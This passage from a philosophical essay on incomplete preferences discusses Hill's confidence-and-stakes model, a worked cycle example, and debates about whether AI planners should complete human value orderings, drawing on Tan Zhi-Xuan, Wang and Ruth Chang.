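*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) starts from the idea that people can be more sure of some beliefs than others. Someone who has seen fifteen balls drawn from an urn, nine of them black, might accept a small bet that pays off on average if more than 40 per cent of the balls are black, but be unable to decide about the same bet with stakes a hundred thousand times higher. Bewley's model can't describe her, because its independence axiom requires her to accept both bets or neither. In Hill's model, a person has a preference only if her confidence in the beliefs behind it is high enough for the stakes. The model represents her beliefs as a nested family of sets of probability distributions, and higher stakes call for a wider set.

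Hill distinguishes two strategies for an agent who has to choose and can't defer. She can respect confidence and use only the beliefs she holds firmly enough for stakes of that size, as when a governor decides whether to allow a nuclear plant or a doctor decides on a treatment. Or she can go on hunches and use every belief she has, however weak, like an entrepreneur with a gut feeling. For a group that disagrees, respecting confidence means taking the full range of opinion into account, and going on hunches means following the board of directors.

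The cautious versions of respecting confidence and going on hunches differ in one axiom. Both compare uncertain options by finding the best sure outcome that each is defensibly at least as good as. A decision maker who respects confidence must make these comparisons at the stakes of the actual decision, while one who goes on hunches may make them at any stakes, however low. Hill proves that both result in maximin, using the wide set of distributions for respecting confidence and the narrowest set for hunches.

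Respecting confidence in this form can lead to a cycle. In Hill's example, the event's probability is 0.6 at low stakes and anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 when a choice could lose 2,000.

| Option | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | 500 | 500 |
| g | 4,100 | −2,000 |
| h | 1,000 | 0 |

She uses the wide range of probabilities for any choice that involves g. The lowest expected value is then 440 for g and 400 for h, so she picks f over g and g over h. For the choice between f and h, she uses only the probability 0.6, which makes h worth 600, so she picks h over f. The value of h changes because the stakes depend on which two options she is comparing.

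Hill removes the cycle by giving each option its own stakes. Then f is worth 500, g 440 and h 600 in every comparison, so she chooses h. If she follows her hunches instead, she uses 0.6 throughout, g is worth 1,660, and she chooses g. Hill proves that any transitive and continuous completion must score each option by a mixture of its lowest and highest expected values over a set of distributions that depends only on that option. If the completion must also be cautious, the score is the lowest expected value.

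This matters for novel outcomes because their stakes are often high. A planner might reasonably follow a hunch when two volunteers ask to share one memory for an afternoon, but refuse to follow the same hunch for a whole population. In Hill's model, a person can have a precise best guess for every probability and still decline to act on it when the stakes are high. But Hill, like Gilboa and colleagues, assumes that she is fully confident in her utilities. Someone unsure how much privacy matters would need a similar family of sets for her values, which Hill's theorems don't provide.

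### Whether anyone should complete the ordering

All these methods need a premise that people didn't supply. Armstrong's procedure sets the averages of unconnected groups equal, Gilboa and colleagues add caution, and Hill's model needs a threshold of confidence for each level of stakes. A weighted average also needs a common scale for its functions. In the example, each of these choices can decide whether people share their memories, so putting them in a program's defaults hides a value judgment from the people it affects.

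In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued against representing human values with a utility function, because a number can't capture the meaning of values such as kindness or dignity, and a single scale assumes that plural values can be traded against one another at some rate. They proposed aligning AI systems with standards suited to each system's role and negotiated by the people affected. Their objection about trade-offs applies more to completions than to an admissible set, which can leave that rate unspecified. Their objection about meaning applies to both, because neither column in the table records why people value privacy.

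Wang's objection concerns who completes the ordering. His ensemble of evaluators might recognise that R and W+ are unranked, but to resolve the choice rather than pick arbitrarily, an agent would have to revise the aims that produced the conflict. Sartre's student does this if he comes to see himself as a son first and a patriot second. Current AI agents lack the autonomy to revise their objectives in this way, and giving it to them would weaken people's control over what the agents pursue. Wang treats this as a trade-off, not a defect that engineers should simply fix.

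The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that in such cases two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Reasons alone then don't settle the choice, but a person can commit to one option, which gives her a new reason for it. If Chang is right, people who commit to R make the completion true of themselves, and the same completion computed by a planner before they commit is only a guess. The account fits an individual choosing a career better than it fits a population, where some people may commit to R and others to W+.

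Defenders of completion can reply that any planner that acts behaves as though it had some complete ordering. This is partly right. A planner that picks R acts as it would with a weight on friendship below 0.389, even if its designers call the values incommensurable. Deferring isn't best on any of the 20 completions if it leaves people permanently in S when R is available, since everyone prefers R to S.

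But acting requires much less than a complete ordering. A planner that picks P isn't acting on any weighting, because no weight puts P first. If it picks R, its designers can treat the pick as a preference for R over W+, which puts the weight on friendship below 0.389. That weight also ranks R above P and W, and P above W, but leaves three pairs unranked. If they instead treat the pick as arbitrary, it ranks nothing, and the next choice between the same options is still open. Gilboa and colleagues' consultant would say that even arbitrary picks commit a person to some extent. This may be reasonable for people, because they can notice the commitment and take it back. But a planner that stores every pick as a preference will apply it to decisions that nobody had in mind, so it should record R as a preference only if people say that they have come to prefer it.
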